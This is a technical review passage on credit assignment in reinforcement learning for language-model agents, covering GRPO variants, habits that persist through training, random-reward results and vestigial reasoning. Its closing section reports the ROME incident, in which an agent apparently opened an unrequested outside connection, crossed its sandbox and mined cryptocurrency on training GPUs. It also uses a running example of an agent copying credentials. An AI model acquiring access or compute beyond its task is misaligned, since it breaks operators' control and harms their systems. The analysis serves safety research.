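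The bound on gradient noise follows from the same fact that makes credit for incidental actions cancel. In an episode of H actions, REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies the reward by the sum of the H actions' log-probability gradients.

1. Given the history before it, each gradient averages to zero.
2. The product of any two gradients in the episode therefore also averages to zero, because the later one averages to zero whatever the earlier one was.
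3. The average squared length of the sum is then just the sum of the H separate averages. If none of these exceeds C, the total is at most CH.
4. A reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase it.

The variance V of one episode's estimate is therefore at most CH. The noise measure ν introduced earlier is V divided by the squared length of the estimator's average gradient. REINFORCE's average is the true gradient g, so

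$$V\le CH,\qquad \nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2}-1$$

If g does not shrink as episodes get longer, ν also grows at most in proportion to H. Suppose a single early choice, such as whether to install the package, accounts for the whole true gradient. Doubling the number of later actions can then double the noise without adding any signal, and the batch may have to double to compensate.

The bound does not cover GRPO's group baseline, PPO's bootstrapping or averaging over episodes of different lengths. It can also be very loose, since the measured variance was about 2 per cent of CH in HalfCheetah and 36 to 55 per cent in Pendulum. But GRPO's noise, ν, did grow with episode length, rising from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum as episodes went from 5 to 200 actions.

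Wei and colleagues combine ν with c, the cosine between an estimator's average and the true gradient, to predict when GRPO overtakes PPO. Writing P for PPO and G for GRPO, the two methods' updates point equally close to the true gradient at a batch size of

$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}$$

For example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. If PPO's critic halves ν to 2,000 but lowers c to 0.9, PPO gives better updates than GRPO in batches of up to about 6,500 episodes. If PPO relies less on the critic, so that c is 0.98 and ν is 3,000, it gives better updates in batches of up to about 21,000 episodes.

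In the Pendulum control task, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO with κ = 0.1 as episodes got longer. It took the lead at 4 episodes per update when episodes lasted 5 actions, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah, another control task, with episodes of 200 actions, the two versions of PPO that relied less on their critics still led GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update, the largest batch tested.

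On terminal tasks, PPO with κ = 0.5 and 128 episodes per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours used to pretrain the critic, which the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that time added to a single run, PPO would use less than half as much GPU time as GRPO. At 2,048 episodes per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less GPU time. The estimates also exclude the sandboxes' processor time, which would add most to the totals for large batches.

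### Comparing actions from the same state

A critic is not the only way to reduce noise. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. The policy makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting point. The algorithm then looks for states that occur more than once, such as the same web page or the same room, and groups the actions taken there. An action at step t of attempt i gets the advantage

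$$A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}+\omega\,\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G_s}{\sigma_s}$$

The left-hand term is the usual GRPO advantage. In the other term, G is the later reward, discounted by γ for each step of delay, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the actions taken in state s. The weight ω was 1. Another version of GiGPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation in both terms.

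Suppose one attempt at a shopping task opens the wrong item, returns to the search results, opens the right item and succeeds. Another attempt clicks to the next page and fails. GRPO gives both item clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. GiGPO ranks the click on the right item highest, the click on the wrong item second because the reward came more steps later, and the click to the next page last.

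If each attempt visits the state once and there is no discounting, the new term is the outcome minus a more specific baseline. Like GRPO, it neither encourages nor discourages an incidental action on average, and it reduces noise when states differ in their chances of success. It adds least at the start of an episode, because all eight attempts share the first state and the new term compares the same outcomes as the GRPO term.

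Discounting lets GiGPO discourage useless steps. Suppose two attempts succeed from the same state, one after 10 steps and the other after 11 because it also copied a credential. If every attempt succeeded, GRPO gives no credit to either. If GiGPO divides by the standard deviation, the term it adds gives the shorter attempt +1 and the longer one −1 at that state, however small the discount. A careful check that takes an extra step would receive the same penalty, but copying the credential within a command the agent needed anyway would receive none.

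Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks lasting up to 50 steps, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Without the divisions, GiGPO completed 86 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 73 per cent for GRPO and 54 per cent for PPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GiGPO completed 90 per cent, GRPO 78 per cent and PPO 80 per cent. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Removing either of GiGPO's two terms substantially lowered the success rate.

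GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of the groups contained at least two actions, partly because untrained agents looped. Where no state recurs, only the GRPO term remains. A terminal agent's file system and command output can differ after every command, so GiGPO might find few matching states beyond the first few steps.

### The problem of small comparison groups

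The comparison groups can be very small. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The eighth took action B and also succeeded. Without discounting, GiGPO's new term gives B an advantage of +0.38 and A an average advantage of −0.05. The update therefore favours B because of one success, even if A is the better action.

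This is mainly noise, although Li and colleagues call it a bias. Suppose B succeeds half the time. When it fails and A again succeeds six times out of seven, B gets −1.73, so its average over the two outcomes is −0.68. Across many groups, the update moves the policy away from B, but in the short run a lucky success can move it toward B, just as the probability of a useless action can drift. The share of states where some action appeared more than once and others may have been tried only once rose from 9 to 28 per cent during training.

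Their method, ECPO, adjusts GiGPO's new term in two ways. It pulls the average return of rarely tried actions towards the average for the state. It also reduces the weight of a state if the choice of action explains little of the variation in outcomes there. In the example, the choice explains only 2 per cent. By the published formulas, leaving out discounting and some further thresholds, B's advantage falls from +0.38 to about +0.03. The fall depends on the weighting, because ECPO rescales the adjusted averages by their own spread, and B would otherwise get +1.34.

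With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised success on ALFWorld to 92.7 per cent, from 87.5 per cent with GiGPO. With the seven-billion-parameter model, success rose from 90.8 to 91.9 per cent, again over three runs for each method. However, the smaller model's success at finding and placing two objects fell by 10 points. GiGPO's success rate also rose with group size, from 71.9 per cent with four attempts per task to 90.6 per cent with ten, as expected if noise is the main problem.

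ECPO does not change the GRPO term, which credits the whole episode. That term could still cause the probability of copying a credential to drift, even if ECPO removed all the noise from comparisons within a state.

### Hindsight credit without a learned classifier

Hindsight credit assignment depends on an action's hindsight probability, which is its probability given that the episode succeeded. Two recent methods for language agents avoid training a classifier to estimate it.

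In HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2026, the policy model itself estimates the hindsight probability of an action. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the model makes an extra pass over the episode with the outcome included in its input, and its new probability for the action serves as the estimate. This needs no additional model, but the estimate is not a measured frequency. If the model associated successful episodes with copying credentials, copying them could get credit even if it had no effect.

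GraphHCA, which Zhu and colleagues propose, replaces the hindsight probability with rates of success. It assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the chance of success Φ depends only on the current state. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio for an action that leads from s to s′ is then

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

Installing the package raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives the ratio of 1.6 found earlier. GraphHCA credits each action with the logarithm of its ratio, which is +0.47 for installing, −0.92 for not installing and 0 for copying the credential. It then standardises this credit across the actions taken from the same state and adds the GRPO advantage.

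To estimate Φ, the algorithm merges eight attempts into one graph, where identical states share a node. Success has a value of 1 and failure has a value of 0. Every other state gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the attempts moved to each one. The factor of 0.95 discourages detours, as GiGPO's discount does.

Valuing each state by the average result of its continuations keeps the credit close to what the policy can currently do. Suppose an agent can succeed quickly by using a test server, but does so in only one of every ten attempts that gain access to it. A method that valued each state by its best continuation would give full credit for gaining access after a single success. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average with the best continuation, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent.

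However, GraphHCA can make the same error as the critic whose only input was whether the agent had the credential. In that example, the agent usually copied the credential after diagnosing the bug. If the diagnosis leaves no trace on the machine, the graph merges histories with and without the diagnosis, and copying gets positive credit although it does nothing. The assumption about Φ rules this case out in theory, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates pool visits with different histories. GiGPO avoids the error because it uses each attempt's actual outcome.

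GraphHCA's calculations took about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, while HCAPO's extra pass took about 10 seconds. GraphHCA also scored higher than HCAPO overall on both ALFWorld and WebShop. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model reached 84 per cent success with GraphHCA, 79 per cent with GiGPO and 71 per cent with GRPO, averaged over three runs.

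### Labelling the role of each step

None of these methods interprets what an action was for. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, have a second language model label each step of an episode. The judge sees up to five steps before and five after, but not the final outcome. Each label has a fixed value:

| Label | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | +1 | Selecting the required item |
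| Useful exploration | +0.5 | Opening a container for the first time |
| No progress | −0.1 | A command that changes nothing |
| Regression | −0.5 | A wrong edit, or a repeated look at something already known |

TRIAGE multiplies the value by a small weight (0.2 in ALFWorld and WebShop) and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In a group where half the attempts succeed, a redundant step gets 0.9 instead of 1 in a successful attempt, and −1.1 instead of −1 in a failed one. TRIAGE then standardises these values over the batch. Under GRPO, the credit for a step with no effect cancels out over many episodes, but TRIAGE consistently penalises steps that the judge considers redundant, whether or not they affect success.

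The same rule can favour a useless acquisition. If the judge labelled copying the credential as useful exploration and the alternative as no progress, copying would have an average edge of 0.12, as strong a push as for an action that raises the chance of success by six percentage points. The judge may also mislabel genuine setup actions, because it is shown only the next five steps. When labelling a package installation at turn 3, it would not be shown the program that first uses the package at turn 40.

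With a seven-billion-parameter model, TRIAGE beat GRPO by 7.9 points on ALFWorld and 7.1 on WebShop, averaged over ten training runs. Its largest gain with a 1.7-billion-parameter model was 18.4 points. Xu and colleagues also found a smaller gain on Search-QA, where agents answer questions by searching, but ran that comparison only once. GiGPO tied with TRIAGE on ALFWorld and scored lower on WebShop. On Search-QA, GiGPO could not usefully compare steps because the retrieved documents made almost every state unique.

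TRIAGE depended on accurate step labels. On 135 steps that people had also labelled, letting the judge reason before answering raised its F1 score for finding regressions in successful episodes from about 24 to 82, averaged over several sizes of judge. F1 combines the share of regressions found with the share of flagged steps that were regressions. When an eight-billion-parameter judge labelled steps without reasoning first, TRIAGE did worse than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. Removing the penalty for regressions lowered performance by 1.8 to 6.1 points, depending on the benchmark, which was more than removing the bonus for exploration did.

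Agents trained with TRIAGE also took 10.4 per cent fewer turns than those trained with GRPO in completed ALFWorld episodes and 14.8 per cent fewer in WebShop. Of these results, this comes closest to counting unneeded actions. It is consistent with less redundancy, but the totals do not show whether the agents cut repeated clicks, unneeded acquisitions or useful checks. Xu and colleagues note that their labels do not identify causes, and that proving a step necessary would require intervening in the environment.

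### Gains over GRPO

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for GRPO and each alternative, as reported in the same paper. The models are versions of Qwen2.5, and the GiGPO figures are for the version without the divisions.

| Method | Parameters | Training runs | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | 72.8 → 86.1 | 56.8 → 67.4 |
| GiGPO | 7 billion | 3 | 77.6 → 90.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
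| ECPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | 72.8 → 92.7 | 52.6 → 71.9 |
| ECPO | 7 billion | 3 | 77.6 → 91.9 | 66.1 → 74.7 |
| HCAPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | 71.1 → 87.0 | 64.1 → 68.5 |
| HCAPO | 7 billion | 3 | 73.4 → 91.4 | 75.4 → 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | 3 | 71.1 → 95.7 | 64.1 → 81.3 |
| GraphHCA | 7 billion | 3 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 75.4 → 82.4 |
| TRIAGE | 7 billion | 10 | 79.6 → 87.5 | 70.1 → 77.2 |

The gains on ALFWorld are large and consistent, but the table can't be used to rank the methods, because results for the same method differ so much between papers. GRPO with the larger model scored 66.1 per cent on WebShop in the GiGPO paper and 75.4 per cent in the GraphHCA paper, slightly higher than GiGPO's score in the GiGPO paper. GiGPO with the smaller model scored 64.6 per cent on WebShop in the tests by Li and colleagues and 74.2 per cent in those by Zhu and colleagues.

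Both of these later papers report PPO and RLOO scores that match those of Feng and colleagues to the decimal, so these baselines were probably not new runs. Xu and colleagues ran all the methods in their comparison under the same protocol.

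## Habits that persist in language-model training

Several groups have tracked useless habits during training, including repeated actions, stock phrases and written reasoning that no longer affects the answer. A habit can persist by chance, because of updates meant for other actions, or because it once had an effect that has since disappeared.

### Repeated actions in ALFWorld

Agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, often repeat actions that have already achieved nothing. Liu, Wu and colleagues ran checkpoints from GRPO training on these tasks, identified the steps where the agent repeated itself, and measured how consistently it did so. They called a repetition highly consistent if it occurred five times in ten trials. Overall consistency did not fall during training, and the share of highly consistent repetitions rose.

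Repetitions were also more common in failed episodes than in successful ones, so their average advantage was negative. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO should have discouraged them. But an agent may repeat itself because it is already stuck. If it will fail whatever it does next, repeating an action doesn't lower the chance of success, so on average GRPO neither encourages nor discourages repeating.

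The rising share of consistent repetitions is also ambiguous, because the share can rise without any repetition becoming more likely. Suppose an agent tends to repeat itself at 100 points, with probability 0.6 at 40 of them and 0.2 at the other 60. If training eliminates 30 of the 60 weaker repetitions and changes nothing else, the share of consistent ones rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

Another measurement gives better evidence that habits can grow stronger. Liu and colleagues used a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each action five times, then tracked how likely the actions judged bad were during training. Some became less likely, but some that were already very likely became even more likely.

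### Gradient coupling

Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to gradient coupling, in which an update meant for one action changes the probability of a similar one. In ALFWorld, the agent has few actions to choose from, and each prompt differs from the last by little more than one new observation. Opening a drawer may be useful only the first time, but the model receives almost the same prompt when it could open the drawer again.

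They tested this on pairs of recorded steps by making a single gradient update on one step and measuring how much the probability of the action at the other step changed. The probabilities shifted noticeably, most when both steps contained the same action in different situations.

Coupling can occur even when credit assignment is correct. An exact gradient would still change the parameters that the two situations share, and so raise the probability of opening the drawer in both.

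To model the effect on a flawed action, Liu and colleagues add a constant push c from similar good actions to the action's own average push. If the flawed action has probability q and lowers the chance of success by r, the total is

$$c-r\,q(1-q)$$

The correction, rq(1 − q), grows as q rises to 0.5 and shrinks as q rises further, so Liu and colleagues call the range above 0.5 the danger zone.

In practice, c depends on how well the agent has learned the good action. Suppose the good action raises the chance of success by 0.4, the flawed one lowers it by 0.1, and 30% of the push on the good action carries over to the flawed one. The table gives the total push on the flawed action.

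| Probability of the good action | Push from coupling | Total push at q = 0.5 | Total push at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.030 | +0.005 | +0.021 |
| 0.90 | +0.011 | −0.014 | +0.002 |
| 0.99 | +0.001 | −0.024 | −0.008 |

In the first row, coupling exceeds the largest possible correction, 0.025, so the flawed action's probability, q, grows whatever its current value. In the second row, coupling and the correction are equal at q = 0.12 and q = 0.88. Between those values, q falls towards 0.12, and it keeps growing only if it is above 0.88. So although the correction starts to weaken at q = 0.5, coupling may not exceed it until q is much higher.

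Growth also stops once the agent has nearly mastered the good action, as in the last row. In the data, too, bad actions began to lose consistency once good actions had become fairly consistent. But by then a habit may be hard to remove, because at q = 0.99 the correction is only 4 per cent of its maximum.

Coupling explains these results better than drift. Drift would make useless actions more likely about as often as less likely, whereas the bad actions that grew more likely here were already common. But the one-step test shows only that coupling exists. To find out how much of the increase coupling caused, researchers would have to add up how all the other updates affected a repeated action over a whole training run.

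### Training the agent to judge its actions

To weaken the coupling, Liu and colleagues also trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad. They wanted the model to represent the two kinds differently, so that an update on one would affect the other less. They labelled an action bad if the agent saw the same observation again, and good if it completed the task. This gave too few good examples, so they added labels from DeepSeek-V3. They also turned the agent's most common mistakes into written advice and put it in the prompt.

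The table shows how adding this method to GRPO changed success rates, in per cent. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Parameters | ALFWorld, average | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 80.8 → 86.5 | 69.7 → 81.5 | 49.0 → 54.5 |
| 7 billion | 89.7 → 92.0 | 85.1 → 89.8 | 57.7 → 63.5 |

Training took about a third longer. The method separated good actions from bad ones. Updates carried over much more between actions of the same kind than between actions of different kinds, and this gap was far wider than under plain GRPO. But the agent also received another model's judgements and written advice, and either could have raised success without changing the coupling. The success rates also don't show whether the agent repeated itself less.

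Liu and colleagues also tried a method developed for mathematics, which reduces the penalties on the tokens that cause most of the coupling. It lowered the smaller model's success on new tasks of familiar kinds from 85.9 to 82.7 per cent. In agent tasks, these tokens contain much of the reasoning the agent needs, so training must still be able to correct them.

Their model implies that flawed actions should be rare before reinforcement learning begins. Their agents first learned from about 300 example episodes. The larger model trained with GRPO completed 85 per cent of the new kinds of ALFWorld task with this stage and 48 per cent without it. Good examples may have made flawed actions rarer, but they also taught the agent how to do the tasks.

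### The echo trap

Training can also make an agent's reasoning repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and a bandit game, where the agent makes one choice between options with uncertain payoffs. Performance usually improved at first and later collapsed. In the bandit game, early responses considered the options' names and likely payoffs in varied ways, but later ones repeated a fixed template, a pattern the researchers call the echo trap.

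Rewards often became more uniform before performance fell. When PPO trained on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards within a group of attempts dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Once the size of the gradient jumped suddenly, training was unlikely to recover. PPO collapsed later than GRPO in the bandit game and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake.

With PPO on FrozenLake, training only on the 75 per cent of tasks with the most varied outcomes delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and training only on the top half prevented it.

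Drift may decide which template first becomes common, but it doesn't favour the same template in every run, whereas the average update can. If several templates lead to the same good choice, as in the earlier example of the three plans, the most common one gains most from each update, even if its wording contributes nothing.

That would explain the loss of variety but not the loss of reward. The benefit of filtering suggests that noise contributes to the collapse. When almost every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the few remaining differences may be mostly luck, and GRPO magnifies them when it divides by the standard deviation. Coupling could then spread these changes to other tasks. The experiments don't separate these causes. Replacing the template with different wording just before the agent chooses could test whether the template itself affects the reward.

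### Rewards assigned by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability, so every action's true advantage was zero. Yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

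The model often wrote Python code and made up the output, since it could not run the program. This habit became more common as the model's accuracy rose, with Python appearing in 65 per cent of answers before training and 95.6 per cent after training with random rewards. The starting model answered correctly 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without, so the habit was useful for mathematics. But correct answers were no more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward, so writing code was incidental to the training reward.

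Much of the improvement was possible without training. Accuracy rose by 15 points when Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence proposing to use Python. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that claimed gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from simple prompting.

Random rewards didn't help every model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, used code in 92 per cent of its answers before training, but did better when it didn't use code.

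### Why random rewards can change behaviour

Drift alone should make code more common in some runs and less common in others. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave rewards with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and accuracy rose in all four cases. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four would rise by chance one time in 16.

The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the direction of the drift to clipping, which limits lucky gains for rare tokens more than for common ones. Without clipping, the gains in accuracy and code use did not recur within 650 steps, and runs with different random seeds rose or fell by chance, as expected if the drift had no direction.

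*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports the opposite result for the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens and, by the paper's calculation, the unclipped part of a response's update was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio doesn't rule out clipping as a cause, because the two parts accumulate at different rates. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so its total grows with the square root of the number of responses, while a consistent bias from clipping grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth the size of the unclipped part would match its total after about 290 responses, and each batch held 2,048. The actual bias may be much smaller, and the runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against clipping as a cause.

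*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. The paper compares the total advantage that correct answers should receive with what they actually receive. If n of G answers are correct, the average loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. With random rewards, correct answers receive an average advantage of zero in both cases. The loss is smaller for the stronger model only because correct rewards would have reinforced its correct answers less. The formula therefore doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a model. The paper's related result, that the loss varies less when most answers are correct, does help explain why strong models fluctuate less.

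Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers (2026)*, a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* also links the gains to shortcuts through memorised answers. Contamination can explain why a change in behaviour raises the test score, but not what changed the behaviour when the rewards were random.

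It also can't explain every gain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had started training on selected, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

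| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the quality of the answers. Gains also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, more than nine-tenths of the total gain across all 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

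Drift can produce such a pattern even if the logit has no average tendency to rise or fall, because random changes in a logit raise a low probability on average. If one logit determined accuracy, raising it by 3 would take accuracy from 13.5 to 76 per cent, while lowering it by 3 would take it only to 1 per cent. This doesn't apply to the Python habit, because an action that starts at 65 per cent can fall further than it can rise.

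Another test by Mao and colleagues suggests coupling. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Training on meaningless questions could therefore change how the model answered real ones, provided the prompts shared the instruction.

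Drift that spreads through coupling best explains how behaviour can change under random rewards. The Python habit probably also needed a push in one direction, and whether clipping supplied it is still disputed. Agent developers could use random rewards as a control. If an agent copied credentials as often after training on random rewards as after training on real ones, developers would not need credit for success to explain the habit.

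### Reasoning that is no longer needed

Reasoning that helps a model reach the rewarded answer early in training can also remain after it stops helping. This is called vestigial reasoning.

A model that approves or rejects loan applications might be trained under a hidden rule that rewards approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. If the model at first mentions nationality in 20 per cent of its written reasoning, and decides correctly 90 per cent of the time when it does and 50 per cent when it doesn't, then mentioning nationality raises the probability of a correct decision by 0.4. The average push towards mentioning it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.064.

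Training meanwhile teaches the model to use nationality directly when it gives its answer, without writing it down. Once the model decides correctly 90 per cent of the time whether or not it mentions nationality, training no longer pushes it to mention nationality more or less often. If it mentions nationality 70 per cent of the time by then, the rate stays near 70 per cent apart from drift and coupling. How common the useless mention becomes depends on whether the model learns faster to write nationality down or to use it directly.

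An agent can likewise keep copying a credential that prompts it to install a package after the copying has stopped being useful. Andy Arditi tested the idea on a model that had learned such a loan task. When he made the model answer without reasoning first, it gave mostly the same answers and was slightly less accurate.

On average, training doesn't reinforce text merely for accompanying good decisions, which contradicts a broader version of the idea, that training preserves any reasoning that once correlated with reward. But text can be reinforced simply because it replaces something worse. Suppose the hidden rule rewards approving applicants with a negative net income. A model that discusses income will usually apply the sensible rule and get the answer wrong. Reasoning about an irrelevant detail does better because it avoids that mistake, so training reinforces it.

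One objection is that training on outcomes alone should remove most useless text, and that many apparent examples come from unfamiliar prompts or from training that also scored the reasoning. Outcome rewards penalise useless text only if it causes mistakes or makes the model run out of space. A length penalty would discourage it in other cases too, but could also encourage the model to compress its reasoning into wording that people can't follow. Others reply that longer text leaves more room to hide information.

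### Measuring whether reasoning affects the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token k and calculated the probability p_k that the model would then give its original answer. The score compares this with the probability p_T after all T tokens:

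$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. A score near zero means that cutting the reasoning short hardly changes the answer.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of reasoning puzzle and rewarded only for its final answers. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Tasks with higher scores before training tended to have higher scores afterwards (rank correlation 0.40). The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

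Useful reasoning can get a low score because the measure can miss important text near the start. Suppose one sentence raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The score is about 0.18 if that sentence comes halfway through the reasoning, but only 0.04 if it comes after the first tenth, because every later cut leaves the sentence in place.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where their two measures of reasoning quality ended lowest, this version did about as well as the one trained with reasoning, or better. The model could therefore learn these tasks without writing out its reasoning, but that doesn't show that the version trained with reasoning ignored what it wrote. A more direct test is to make the version trained with reasoning answer immediately, as Arditi did.

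Where the score started high and fell, the reasoning most likely mattered at first and later stopped mattering. Where it started low, the reasoning probably never mattered much, and the model kept writing it because outcome rewards did little to discourage it. But Wang and colleagues found that their agents often went back to choosing actions directly when reasoning brought no extra reward.

Yu and colleagues also found two ways to make the reasoning affect the answer more. Training on a small set of good worked examples before reinforcement learning raised the score, as did adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer. The added reward did not reduce accuracy compared with ordinary training.

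Researchers could adapt the measurement to an agent's early actions. For example, an agent might keep reading every configuration file at the start of a task because the contents once guided its later steps, even though it has since learned the usual settings. Removing the contents from its context and checking whether its later steps change would show whether it still uses them.

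## What reports of acquisitive behaviour in training can show

Two developers have reported agents that acquired access or computing power without being asked to. Both accounts describe the acts in detail but give much less evidence about whether training had reinforced them.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. It then compared the alert times with its training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. In one case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote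 access. An agent had also used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

The task prompts had not asked for these acts, and the tasks did not require them. *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental act serves a goal and a side effect does not have to. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent that escaped and then used its freedom to mine. *Let It Flow* lists the connection and the mining as separate observations and does not say one led to the other.

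It is also unclear which model was acting. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the mining attempt happened during training, and the paper refers to reinforcement-learning logs. But the paper's account appears in its section on preparing data, a stage in which the team also used other models to generate example episodes. If one of those models was responsible, ROME's reward could not have reinforced the acts beforehand.

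According to a later statement attributed to Alibaba, a model asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, all within an isolated sandbox. That would make the mining a misguided attempt at the task. But the statement doesn't explain the outside connection, and it conflicts with the paper's report that the behaviour crossed the sandbox's boundary.

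The paper doesn't show that the acts became more common with training. The alerts recurred intermittently over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. This is only weak evidence against a steep rise, because the number of alerts also depends on how many episodes were running and what the firewall could detect. The team analysed its logs statistically, but published categories of unsafe behaviour instead of counts. The paper also doesn't compare success rates with and without the acts, and an act can affect the chance of success even when the task doesn't require it.

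In response, the team created training tasks with hidden security traps, such as malicious files in a code repository, and paired them with example episodes that avoided unsafe actions. The team planned to use these in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The account doesn't include the rate of unsafe actions before and after this change.

### How ROME's training assigned credit

ROME's final training method, IPA, is a version of REINFORCE without a critic. It divides an episode into chunks, each of which usually ends in a tool call, and gives every token in a chunk the same credit. For chunk k, the credit is

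$$G_k=\gamma^{\Delta_k}R$$

where R is the final reward, Δ_k is the number of chunks from there to the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The reward is positive only if the agent's work passes every test. With γ = 0.95, the first of 50 chunks gets 8 per cent of the reward, and with γ = 0.99 it gets 61 per cent.

Under this rule, a chunk's credit depends only on its position and the outcome, so the rule doesn't identify which chunks caused success. Like GiGPO's discount, it slightly discourages useless acts that take an extra tool call. If γ is 0.95 and the chance of success is 0.5, one extra call has the same effect on the average update as lowering that chance by 2.5 percentage points.

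Two other features of the formula could affect how often incidental acts occur. It subtracts no baseline from the reward, so if failures score zero, its updates are noisier than they would be with a group-mean baseline, which allows more drift. It also doesn't correct for successful episodes having come from an older policy, and the missing correction pulls the frequency of an incidental act back towards its earlier level.

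IPA can also reinforce an act merely because it accompanied success. On hard tasks, it starts the agent partway through a successful episode, which may come from the policy itself or a stronger model, and trains the policy to imitate the chunks before that point. If those chunks included an unneeded connection, imitation would make the connection more likely. Credit for the connection would not cancel out as it usually does, because the policy would be copying a fixed example instead of sampling both with and without the connection. The paper does not say that any of these examples contained the acts the firewall flagged.

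The account of the incident doesn't specify whether IPA was in use at the time. The team had started with a simpler version of REINFORCE that applied the same reward across a whole episode, and the acts may have occurred under either method.

### Rival explanations

At least five explanations fit what the paper reports. The table shows the pattern each would usually produce if researchers measured how often the act occurred at successive checkpoints and then re-ran episodes from the same point with the act forced or blocked.

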